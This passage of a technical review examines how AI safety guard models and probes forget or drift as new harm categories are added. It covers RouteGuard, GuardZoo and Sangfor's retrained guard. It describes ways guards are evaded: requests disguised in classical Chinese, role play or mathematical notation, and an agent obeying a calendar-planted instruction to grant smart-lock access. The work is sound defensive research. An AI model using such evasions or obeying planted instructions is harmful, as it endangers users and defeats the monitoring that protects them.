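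Refusal rate is a poor measure of a guard model, because its job is to output a label. When Llama Guard 3 correctly detects a harmful prompt, it writes "unsafe" and a category code, not a refusal. Originally, 5% of its outputs counted as refusals and 90% as ambiguous, which suggests that the refusal keywords missed its correct answers. Training on Alpaca's written answers may have made it write more sentences, some of which happened to look like refusals.

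*DataShield* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made chat models more willing to comply with requests in general but left their perception of harm intact. If guards behave the same way, a fall in refusals overstates the loss of detection.

Twenty prompts is also a very small sample, with each prompt counting for five percentage points. Granite Guardian's drop is far too large to be due to chance, but Llama Guard 3's rise from one refusal to three could easily be due to chance.

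Hossain and colleagues ran a larger test on WildGuard, using prompts from four public benchmarks and Llama Guard 3 as the judge of its outputs. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a harmful output, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. Their table shows a rise in 11 of 22 categories, no change in nine and a fall in two (the text gives 14 rises). The sharpest rise was in malware, from 10% to 40%. The percentages imply only 10 or 16 prompts per category, so the malware rise was probably from one prompt to four. This test still treats WildGuard as a chatbot, because it measures whether the guard wrote something harmful, not whether it flagged the prompt. The study measures neither recall nor the false positive rate.

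The training data also differed from what a developer would use to add a category. Alpaca trains a guard to answer instructions rather than label them. A developer adding gambling facilitation would train on gambling conversations with verdicts in the guard's usual format. This might do less damage because the task stays the same, but it might also cause errors that harmless data would not, such as labelling old scam requests as gambling. The study is good evidence that a short update on harmless data can break a guard, but it does not estimate how much a guard forgets when it learns a new harm. The RouteGuard experiments, which fine-tune Qwen3Guard on one family of harms after another, are closer to that case.

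### A penalty on moving the safety directions

Elastic weight consolidation restricts changes to a model's weights. Hossain and colleagues' penalty restricts changes to the vectors those weights produce:

1. Before fine-tuning, run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guard and record the vectors at several layers.
2. Find the 32 directions at each layer that carry the most variation, after adding extra copies of the difference between the harmful and harmless averages so that this difference dominates.
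3. During fine-tuning, run the same 80 prompts through the changing guard and penalize any movement along those directions.

The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat F_\ell \odot U_\ell\big(h_\ell(x) - h^0_\ell(x)\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector for safety prompt $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $h^0_\ell(x)$ is the original guard's vector. $U_\ell$ extracts the components along the 32 directions, and $\hat F_\ell$ gives more weight to directions along which the vectors are large. A move of 0.5 along a direction with weight 2 adds (2 × 0.5)² = 1 to the sum, while the same move along a direction with weight 0.5 adds about 0.06. Movement in all other directions adds nothing. Every 20 steps, the method raises the strength $\lambda_t$ if the new task and the penalty would change the weights in opposing directions, and lowers it if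 they agree.

With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts after fine-tuning, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. The evidence that Granite Guardian's internal structure recovered is less consistent. In a table, the distance between harmful and harmless averages returns to 93% of its original value, but in a plot of the same layer it reaches only 14% (2.80, compared with 20.39 originally).

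The comparison also favours the penalty because the protected guards trained with 80 safety prompts that the unprotected guards never saw. Replaying those prompts with their correct labels might have worked equally well, but Hossain and colleagues do not report that baseline. They also do not say whether the 20 test prompts overlap with the 40 harmful ones in the penalty. Any overlap would inflate the recovery.

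A developer using the penalty would need prompts from every old category. In WildGuard, the attack success rate for physical harm rose from zero to 10% with the penalty but stayed at zero without it. The increase probably reflects a single prompt, but Hossain and colleagues attribute it to limited coverage of physical harm among the safety prompts.

### Classifiers that read another model's vectors

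Some safety classifiers are probes, which are small classifiers that take a chat model's internal vectors as input instead of text. A probe needs little extra compute because the chat model has already computed the vectors, but updating the chat model changes the probe's input even if the probe itself stays the same.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem. They trained a probe on vectors from Qwen language models for 7,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They then added random noise to the vectors of 2,000 test comments, rescaled the vectors to length one and ran the unchanged probe on them.

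Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the same AUC that Kim and colleagues used for their detectors. It is the probability that the probe scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so ROC-AUC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

With noise of size 0.02, the probe's ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. The noise pushed vectors well past the probe's boundary, so its confidence stayed high. A developer who monitored only average confidence could miss the failure.

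However, the shift was much larger than the rotation of about 1° that Sahoo and colleagues equate it with. Their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. Adding noise of that length to a vector of length one rotates it by about 31°. They also report a collapse when they add one fixed vector to every input. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector moves all the scores by nearly the same amount and should barely change their order. They acknowledge that real updates may shift vectors differently.

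Real updates damage the ranking of prompts less than independent noise does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors built from those models. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, about as much as in the simulation, yet AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on one set of prompts and between −0.015 and +0.053 on another. Real updates preserve much of the ranking because they move similar prompts in similar ways.

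Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage. After fine-tuning with LoRA or its variants, between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 3% or fewer after compression alone. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, since Duan tested probes at six fixed depths and Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new vectors to the old ones, and feeding the probe the mapped vectors. By Duan's criteria, this repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it.

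After a model update, a safety probe can still rank prompts well but fail at its old threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In 18 tests on public model updates, AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.0058. But the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe instead missed more harmful prompts. Its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, even though it ranked prompts almost as well as before.

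This failure is easy to fix. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold until the model flagged 1% of them again. This returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine tests for which they report the repair. A guard that generates text also has a threshold, set on the probability of "unsafe", and adding a category can shift that probability for every message. Before concluding that such a guard has forgotten an old harm, its developer should check whether a new threshold restores the detections.

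### Keeping safety behaviour in chat models

Researchers studied forgetting after harmless fine-tuning in chat models before they studied it in guards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), training Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca raised the share of test prompts that drew a highly harmful answer from 0.3% to 16.1%. With a learning rate two and a half times as high, the share rose to 34.2%, so the learning rate matters as well as the data.

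In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether continual learning methods prevent this. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless data for a new task. The table gives the attack success rate on harmful prompts and the share of new tasks solved, both in percent.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths solved | Attack success after coding | Coding solved |
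|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

Dark Experience Replay stores old examples with the old model's raw output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. Its abbreviation, DER, is also used for the unrelated method that expands its network at every stage. For the maths task, Dark Experience Replay stored only 250 safety examples, and Learning without Forgetting stored none. This version of Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's final vectors for the new data close to the old model's. It is similar to Hossain and colleagues' penalty but needs no safety prompts.

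A-GEM and Learning without Forgetting did far better here than on the ten digits. The chat model only had to keep refusing harmful requests while learning something unrelated. It never had to tell a new class from an old one, which these methods had failed to do with the digits.

These methods struggled more when the new data contradicted the old. When Alssum and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data, the attack success rate with Learning without Forgetting was 2.7% when a tenth of the data was harmful, but 55.6% when a fifth was. With Dark Experience Replay, the rate rose only to 3.5%. Adding a harm category creates the same kind of conflict, and Dark Experience Replay could then preserve the old guard's "safe" scores for content that now counts as harmful.

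Protection also led to false alarms. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of safe prompts that merely sounded harmful, compared with 3.0% for the model trained with Learning without Forgetting. Alssum and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to grade the chat models' answers, but did not test any of these methods on a guard model.

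Changing the training method may also reduce forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for generating correct answers itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways on maths, science questions and tool use. When the two methods produced similar gains on the new task, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on older benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

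They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to answer $y$. Suppose a guard gives a gambling request a 0.2 probability of being unsafe. One update raises this to 0.6 and another to 0.99. Both now flag the request at a threshold of 0.5, but the divergence is 0.33 in the first case and 3.19 in the second. If Shenfeld and colleagues' rule holds for guards, the second update should forget more.

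The divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in small image networks and 71% in the language models. Movement of internal vectors explained only about half of the variation in the image networks, which is a reason for caution about penalizing such movement. Reinforcement learning was not essential to limit forgetting, since supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting in the image experiment.

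In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and their old tasks included two safety datasets. Supervised training gave much of the same benefit when the model generated new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they did not test guard models. The advantage may be smaller for a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", because reinforcement learning reduces forgetting partly by favoring correct answers close to what the model would already have said, and such a guard has only one correct answer for each input. A guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict would have more correct answers to choose from.

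## RouteGuard: a separate small model for each family of harms

Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard to avoid the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause. It uses a separate small model, called an expert, for each family of related harms. Another model, the router, selects which experts process each conversation. To add a family, a developer trains a new expert and updates the router but leaves the existing experts unchanged.

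### How the router and the experts work

Every part of RouteGuard is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model. Each expert has 0.6 billion parameters, and the router has 0.6, 4 or 8 billion. Each version is named after its router's size, so RouteGuard-8B has the 8-billion-parameter router.

1. The router reads the conversation and writes the set of families it finds there, such as {agent, cyber}. If it finds no harm, it writes an empty set, which Mo and colleagues call the null route.
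2. Each expert in that set reads the conversation separately. It lists the violated categories within its own family, or writes "none".
3. The system merges the lists. If the router chose the null route or every expert answered "none", the verdict is safe.

In one of the test conversations, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior, each of which belongs to a different expert. If the router selects only the agent family, the verdict can still be "unsafe", but the system misses the other two labels.

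Each expert's training data include harmless conversations and harms from other families, both labeled "none". The table compares each expert's macro F1 on its own family with that of single Qwen3Guard models that cover all the families.

| Family | Categories | 0.6B expert | Single 0.6B model | Single 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cyber | Cyberattack, copyright, sensitive information | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
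| Harm | Physical harm, self-harm, mental health crisis, animal abuse, child abuse | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Social | Hate, controversial topics, misinformation, sexual content | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent | Non-violent unethical behavior | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

The experts beat a single model of their own size in four families and a single model 13 times larger in three. Most of the advantage was in agent safety. Using larger experts added little.

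### GuardZoo: the data behind the tests

Mo and colleagues trained and tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations (16,423 unsafe and 16,037 safe) that they assembled from nine public datasets. The datasets categorized harms differently, so the researchers merged overlapping categories into 19, then combined those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

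The researchers also relabelled every conversation. Three commercial language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each gave a verdict and a list of categories. The researchers accepted the labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three models agreed on both. Human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, but 62% of the labels came from agreement among three language models. If all three labeled a harmful conversation safe, it went into GuardZoo as safe. A guard that made the same mistake would then be scored as correct.

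To test the guards on unfamiliar data, the researchers set aside two whole sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which together contain 6,663 conversations. They used 80% of the rest for training and 20% for testing.

### Adding five families one after another

In the expansion experiment, Mo and colleagues introduced the families in the order agent, harm, social, cyber and non-violent. They fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on each new family. For RouteGuard, they trained a new 0.6-billion-parameter expert at each stage and froze the earlier ones. They then updated the router on a 20% sample from all the families introduced so far.

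The single models got worse at naming categories as new families of harms were added, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. Mo and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, without exact figures, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The losses were largest in macro F1 and micro F1 (which pools the labels from all categories, so common categories count for more). Both scores use only unsafe conversations, so they don't count false alarms on harmless ones.

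The safe-or-unsafe verdict degraded less than the category labels, much as van de Ven and colleagues' network forgot less when it only classified inputs as "even" or "odd".

However, the comparison favours RouteGuard because its router trained on old examples at every update (replay), while the single models trained only on the new family. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment assumes access to old data and does not test learning without it. By the last stage, a fifth of the full training set would be about 4,100 conversations.

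A fairer baseline would fine-tune a single Qwen3Guard on the new family plus the same 20% sample. Replay alone prevented most of the forgetting in the digit experiments, so it might also account for much of RouteGuard's advantage. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the separate experts contributed.

### Forgetting in the router

A frozen expert cannot forget, but it is useless if the router stops sending it the right conversations. Mo and colleagues showed how much routing matters by keeping the same five experts and replacing the router with simpler methods. One method found the most similar training conversations and copied their routes. It reached a micro F1 of 55.4%, compared with 72.2% for the 8-billion-parameter router, and an F1 on the verdict of 71.5%, compared with 91.5%.

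Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in a router directly in *SAME*. They taught eight tasks in sequence to a model that handles images and text. The model used a "mixture of experts", in which routers inside the network set how much weight each expert gets. The researchers then tested the first task with its original experts but with routers from later stages, and accuracy fell by 0.8% to 2.1%.

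Routing errors could do more damage in RouteGuard, because its router either calls an expert or does not, and an expert it wrongly skips contributes nothing. Xie and colleagues' routers blend several experts, so a small routing error changes the mixture only slightly.

Replaying old examples to the router is a common precaution. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026), a paper on recognising people's movements from wireless signals, warns that updating a router on new data alone can overwrite its old decisions. Its solution is also to freeze the trained experts and replay a small sample from every earlier setting. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) says that earlier methods have largely not addressed the routing drift caused by adding experts.

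Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found mixed results with a similar design in a general language model. They added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety one at a time, training the router on a 5% sample from all domains. The maths score fell only slightly, from 57.9 to 56.2, as they added the other three experts, and the code score rose from 48.1 to 49.9.

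However, the model's chat score fell from 48.9 before any expert was added to 38.7 at the end, even though the system kept a frozen expert to preserve the original abilities. Retraining on everything lowered the score only to 43.2. The router may not be the only cause of the larger drop, because Morrison and colleagues also changed and averaged some layers that the experts share. RouteGuard avoids that source of damage because its experts share no layers.

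A developer who replays old examples to RouteGuard's router also has to update the examples' labels. Before the cyber expert exists, the correct route for the smart-lock conversation is {agent}. Once that expert is added, the route should also include cyber, and replaying the old label would train the router not to call the new expert. This could affect many examples, because harms in GuardZoo often overlap.

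### Comparison with joint training

When all the training data were available at once, RouteGuard did only slightly better than the best single models on familiar sources. The table gives F1 in percent for the largest version of RouteGuard and two single models that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data.

| Guard | Verdict, familiar sources | Categories (micro), familiar sources | Verdict, new sources | Categories (micro), new sources |
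|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.26 | 71.84 | 36.94 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.46 | 70.35 | 66.11 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 72.21 | 66.33 | 53.00 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard-8B beats Qwen3Guard-8B by 0.37 points in micro F1 and by 0.20 points in verdict accuracy, which is about ten of roughly 5,160 conversations. RouteGuard-8B is also the larger system, because it adds five experts to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard router. With the smallest router, RouteGuard's verdicts were worse than those of a single 0.6-billion-parameter model (88.67% vs. 89.81%), although its macro F1 for categories was five points higher.

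The new sources give better evidence that specialisation improves accuracy. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that RouteGuard-8B caught about 850 harmful conversations there, compared with about 360 for Qwen3Guard-8B, but raised about 110 more false alarms. The choice of base model matters too. Without any experts, Llama Guard 3 had almost the same verdict F1 as RouteGuard and caught about 990 harmful conversations. RouteGuard's main advantages over it were about 300 fewer false alarms and better category labels.

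A system that needs both a router and an expert to detect a harm will probably miss more harms and raise fewer false alarms. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) found that cascades of social bias detectors likewise had lower false positive rates overall but slightly higher miss rates.

Saving compute on updates is a stronger argument for RouteGuard than accuracy on familiar data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so retraining a single 8-billion-parameter guard on a full dataset of size $N$ takes about $8N$ units. Updating an 8-billion-parameter router on a fifth of the data takes $8 \times 0.2N = 1.6N$, and training a new expert on the full dataset takes at most another $0.6N$. The total is at most $2.2N$, just over a quarter of the compute for joint retraining.

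Most of this saving comes from using a fifth of the data for the large model, which a developer could also do with a single guard. RouteGuard may still have an advantage, because its frozen experts keep what they learned from the full data, while a single guard might lose some of it. Testing is also simpler, because an old expert gives the same answer as before to any conversation it still receives.

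Morrison and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between performance and the amount of retraining. Their system scored 49.1 on average across seven kinds of task, compared with 50.5 for full retraining, but adding a domain did not require retraining the existing experts. Developers with the resources for joint retraining may still prefer it, as Sangfor does for its production guard.

### Harms that no expert covers

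RouteGuard can let an unfamiliar harm through at either step. Suppose no expert covers gambling facilitation and a user asks for help running an illegal casino. The router may match the request to none of its harm families and choose the null route, so no expert checks it. The router may instead send the request to the non-violent expert, which has learned to output "none" for harms outside its list. In both cases the system labels the request safe.

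GuardZoo itself may contain an example. Mo and colleagues' list of experts covers only 14 of the 15 categories, leaving out terrorism and organized crime. The list may simply be incomplete. But if no expert covers that category, the training rule makes the null route the correct answer for the 154 GuardZoo conversations that violate only that category.

Conversations that the router recognises as harmless and conversations that fit no family both take the null route. A developer could run a general guard on everything that takes this route, but this would add computation and another source of false alarms. Testing the router on each new family before adding its expert would show how many of those harms had been passing as safe.

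### How false alarms add up

Separate detectors can make a system worse even if none of them forgets anything. Suppose a developer builds one detector for each of GuardZoo's 15 categories, runs all of them on every conversation and blocks the conversation if any detector flags it. Each one wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations that the system blocks is

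$$1-(1-0.005)^{15} = 0.072$$

or about 7.2%. With five detectors it would be 2.5%, and with ten 4.9%. In practice, detectors often make mistakes on the same conversations. If all 15 flagged exactly the same harmless conversations, the total would stay at 0.5%, and if no two ever flagged the same one, it would be 7.5%.

The developer could compensate by raising every detector's threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes two standard corrections for using several statistical tests to monitor a safety classifier, and the same calculations apply here. For a total false positive rate of $\alpha$ across $k$ detectors, the Šidák correction allows each detector a rate of $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/k}$, but it assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. The Bonferroni correction allows each detector $\alpha/k$ and works whether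 or not the errors are independent.

To keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.5% with 15 detectors, both corrections limit each detector to about 0.033%, or one false alarm in 3,000 harmless conversations. Meeting that limit would require higher thresholds, which would reduce recall. Each new detector would lower the limit for all the others, so adding a harm could reduce recall on old harms even if their detectors' weights stayed the same.

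Routing changes the calculation because most harmless conversations never reach most experts. RouteGuard raises a false alarm only if the router sends a harmless conversation to at least one expert and one of those experts flags it. If the router sends 3% of harmless conversations to at least one expert, and the experts flag 40% of those, the false positive rate is 0.03 × 0.40 = 1.2%. At that routing rate, the false positive rate cannot exceed 3%, however many experts there are.

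The 40% in this example is much higher than the 0.5% for each detector above because conversations that the router misclassifies are likely to be difficult for the experts too, especially as the router and experts are all versions of Qwen3Guard. The 3% limit can also change with every update, since a new family gives the router another way to mistake a harmless conversation for a harmful one. After adding an expert, a developer would need to measure how often the router sends harmless conversations to any expert and how often it still sends old harms to the right one.

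## Sangfor: a production guard retrained through six new threats

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, adds harms more simply than RouteGuard does. It keeps a single small guard model and retrains it on old and new data together whenever a new threat gets past it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six of these updates, which Sangfor made between April and June 2026 while the guard was screening customers' traffic. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters and writes a verdict, a broad harm category and a short justification for each conversation.

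The lead author did the work as an intern at Sangfor and two co-authors are employees there, so people who work on the product also measured its performance. They have published their nine test sets, so others can test different guards on the same threats.

Three of the threats were harm categories that the guard had never trained on:

- Territorial-sovereignty misinformation slips a false claim about which country a place belongs to into an otherwise ordinary sentence.
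- Physical-harm misinformation is confident safety advice that would injure anyone who followed it, for example during a gas leak.
- Gambling facilitation coaches people in betting or cheating, or encourages them to gamble.

In the other three threats, attackers disguised familiar kinds of harmful requests by rewriting them in classical Chinese, framing them as role play or expressing them in mathematical notation.

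### One round of the update

1. Sangfor's staff confirm the threat, which they may hear about from a customer, meet in their own attack tests or notice in unusual traffic. They describe it, state where its boundary lies and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Three large language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4, use this material to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
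3. Automated checks send back examples whose labels don't fit the staff's boundary, and batches that cover the threat unevenly.
4. The deployed guard judges each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard finds difficult and drops many of the easy ones.
5. The system trains a new guard, starting from the base model Qwen3-1.7B, on everything it has kept from this round and all earlier rounds.
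6. It tests the new guard on the new threat and on every earlier one, then releases it, trains it further or generates more data.

When the threat is a new category, all the harmless examples are near-misses on the same topic. In the gambling round, harmful examples asked for things like betting strategies, while harmless ones discouraged gambling or discussed how to stop it. With unrelated harmless examples, the guard could have done well in training by flagging every mention of betting. On the gambling test set, the false positive rate fell from 17.8% for the original guard to 1.5% after the gambling update. Ming and colleagues credit the near-misses with keeping false positives low, but they did not train a guard without near-misses for comparison.

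For a disguised harm, a language model works out rewriting rules from the staff's examples, then applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 labeled ones. It disguises harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones, so the guard can't simply learn that classical Chinese is dangerous.

Step 4 first selects the examples that are hard for the deployed guard, meaning that the guard gets them wrong in any of the eight attempts or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower on them. Suppose that 1,200 harmful examples and 400 harmless ones are hard, because the guard tends to miss the new threat. The system keeps all 1,600 and adds some easy examples. It adds a quarter as many easy examples as hard ones for the class the guard handles worse (300 harmful) and half as many for the other class (200 harmless). The easy examples reinforce what the guard already does correctly and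 partly offset the tilt towards harmful examples.

### Why retraining on everything limits forgetting

Step 5 is joint retraining. When a developer fine-tunes an existing guard on gambling examples alone, the training loss doesn't measure the guard's judgments about role play, so the loss can fall even as those judgments get much worse. Sangfor's training set also includes the role-play examples, so a change that harmed those judgments would raise the loss on them, and training would counteract it. Each version also starts again from the base model, so the new data doesn't overwrite an earlier guard. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the result without affecting the next version.

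(An overview equation in the paper has training start from the deployed guard instead. The detailed description and the training settings both give the base model as the starting point.)

The training set presumably also includes the roughly 200,000 Chinese and English records used to train the original guard, because the guard kept its general abilities. Training also took about six hours, far longer than a few thousand new examples would need. Each round keeps 50% to 70% of its 4,000 examples, so six rounds add at most 17,000, equal to about 8% of the original data.

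*Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon et al., 2025) explains why keeping plenty of old data works. As the stored sample grows, its distribution approaches that of the full old data, so the loss on the stored and new data together approaches the loss of training on all the data at once. In experiments on CIFAR-100, forgetting shrank as memory grew, but networks that continued from their old weights became worse at learning new classes. Resetting the weights before each stage restored that ability. Sangfor's fresh start should therefore help with the new threat as well as the old ones.

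*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) continued training an existing model with all the old data available and matched retraining from scratch with 2.7 times less computation. If that ratio held for Sangfor, training would take a little over two hours instead of six, but each version would inherit any flaws in the previous one.

Joint retraining needs the old data, but storage is rarely the obstacle. Cho and colleagues put the price of storing a terabyte at under $25 a month, and 200,000 short conversations take up far less than a terabyte. Privacy is the harder constraint, but most of what Sangfor keeps from each round is synthesized text, which may be easier to retain than the traffic that prompted it. A developer who had deleted the original training set could not copy the procedure.

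Ming and colleagues don't describe relabelling old "safe" conversations about betting. The guard still learned the gambling category almost perfectly, so probably either there were few such conversations or the new examples outweighed them.

### Scores over six updates

The table gives each version's F1 on the six threats, with harmful as the positive class. Scores in italics are from before the guard had trained on that threat.

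| Version and threat added | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Physical harm | Gambling | Role play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | *72.68* | *21.56* | *60.96* | *52.42* | *84.13* | *57.95* |
| 1 (classical Chinese) | 96.65 | *24.62* | *71.29* | *58.05* | *86.82* | *57.40* |
| 2 (territorial claims) | 96.11 | 98.98 | *70.00* | *55.46* | *84.77* | *62.85* |
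| 3 (physical harm) | 95.56 | 98.85 | 99.21 | *59.97* | *87.05* | *64.69* |
| 4 (gambling) | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 | *87.33* | *66.61* |
| 5 (role play) | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | 98.44 | *68.67* |
| 6 (mathematical notation) | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

By version 6, F1 had fallen below its earlier best by 0.41 points on classical Chinese, 0.24 on territorial claims, 0.39 on physical harm, 0.83 on gambling and 0.57 on role play. Average forgetting, by Chaudhry and colleagues' measure, was therefore 0.49 points.

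The actual loss may be even smaller. The largest fall, in gambling, amounts to about six more errors on a test set of 756 conversations. The measure also compares the final score with the best of several noisy scores, so it tends to be above zero even when a guard has forgotten nothing.

Ming and colleagues drew these test sets from production traffic, while most of the training examples were synthetic, so high scores mean that the guard learned more than the style of its synthetic examples. But the researchers say the sets consist of traffic that the guard had misjudged, plus some harmless cases written by staff. Selecting past mistakes makes the older versions look worse than they would on ordinary traffic, so the rise from version 0 is probably exaggerated. This affects the comparison between later versions less.

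They also reproduced three published attacks, one for each kind of disguise. Version 6 reached F1 scores of 94.03 on classical Chinese, 97.08 on role play and 92.36 on mathematical notation. These sets contain only harmful items, so precision is always 100% and F1 comes out higher than recall. If recall is $R$, then

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R}$$

An F1 of 92.36 means a recall of about 86%, so the guard still missed about one in seven of these attacks. The other two scores correspond to recalls of about 89% and 94%.

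Recall on the reproduced classical Chinese attacks also varied more between versions than the main table suggests. It was about 89% at version 1, 95% at version 3 and 89% again at version 6. From version 3 to version 6, F1 on Sangfor's own classical Chinese traffic rose slightly, so a single test set for a threat can miss a change of this size.

Ming and colleagues repeated the whole sequence with three other base models of two to eight billion parameters. All three finished with F1 scores above 95 on all six threats. Only the first and last versions of these guards have published scores, so readers can't calculate how much the guards forgot along the way.

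### General screening

Six public benchmarks measure whether the guard still recognises harms in general. XSTest focuses on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and CHiSafetyBench is in Chinese.

| Benchmark | Version 0 | Lowest of versions 1–6 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 86.26 | 88.46 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 85.82 | 86.60 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 80.86 | 82.68 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.00 | 73.76 | 76.76 |
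| CHiSafetyBench | 88.54 | 88.54 | 91.55 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 91.11 | 94.70 |

Five of the six scores were higher at version 6 than at the start, and the sixth was 0.24 points lower. The largest drop in a single update came after gambling was added, when the score on OpenAI's moderation data fell from 77.75 to 73.76. It regained most of that loss in the next version. Benchmark scores held up almost as well with the larger base models, where the largest loss between the first and last versions was 1.68 points.

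However, these pooled scores can hide losses in a rare category. Before the first update, Sangfor's policy had ten broad categories, including terrorism, self-harm and subversion of state power, but Ming and colleagues give no separate results for them. *Alteron* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing successive versions of text classifiers, found that a new version can perform better overall and still fail more often on inputs where its decision should have stayed the same.

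### The corrective stage

After supervised retraining on all the data, versions 1 and 5 still fell short of the release standard, with F1 scores of 92.65 and 93.46 on their new threats. The system then trained them further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using data from all the threats learned so far. The guard writes eight answers for each example, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The reward depends mainly on whether the verdict is right. It penalizes missed harms more than false alarms and gives more weight to examples that the guard often gets wrong.

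| Threat | Version 4 | Version 5 before GRPO | Version 5 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 95.23 | 93.76 | 96.41 |
| Territorial claims | 99.36 | 97.62 | 98.99 |
| Physical harm | 99.61 | 97.59 | 99.21 |
| Gambling | 98.61 | 97.03 | 99.03 |
| Role play (new) | 87.33 | 93.46 | 98.44 |
| Mathematical notation (not yet learned) | 66.61 | 73.19 | 68.67 |

Before GRPO, version 5 had lost 1.5 to 2.0 points on every earlier threat, although its training set included all the data for those threats. Average forgetting over the four earlier threats, by Chaudhry and colleagues' measure, was 2.1 points before GRPO and 0.15 after it. GRPO, as well as joint retraining, therefore helped keep the losses at version 6 small.

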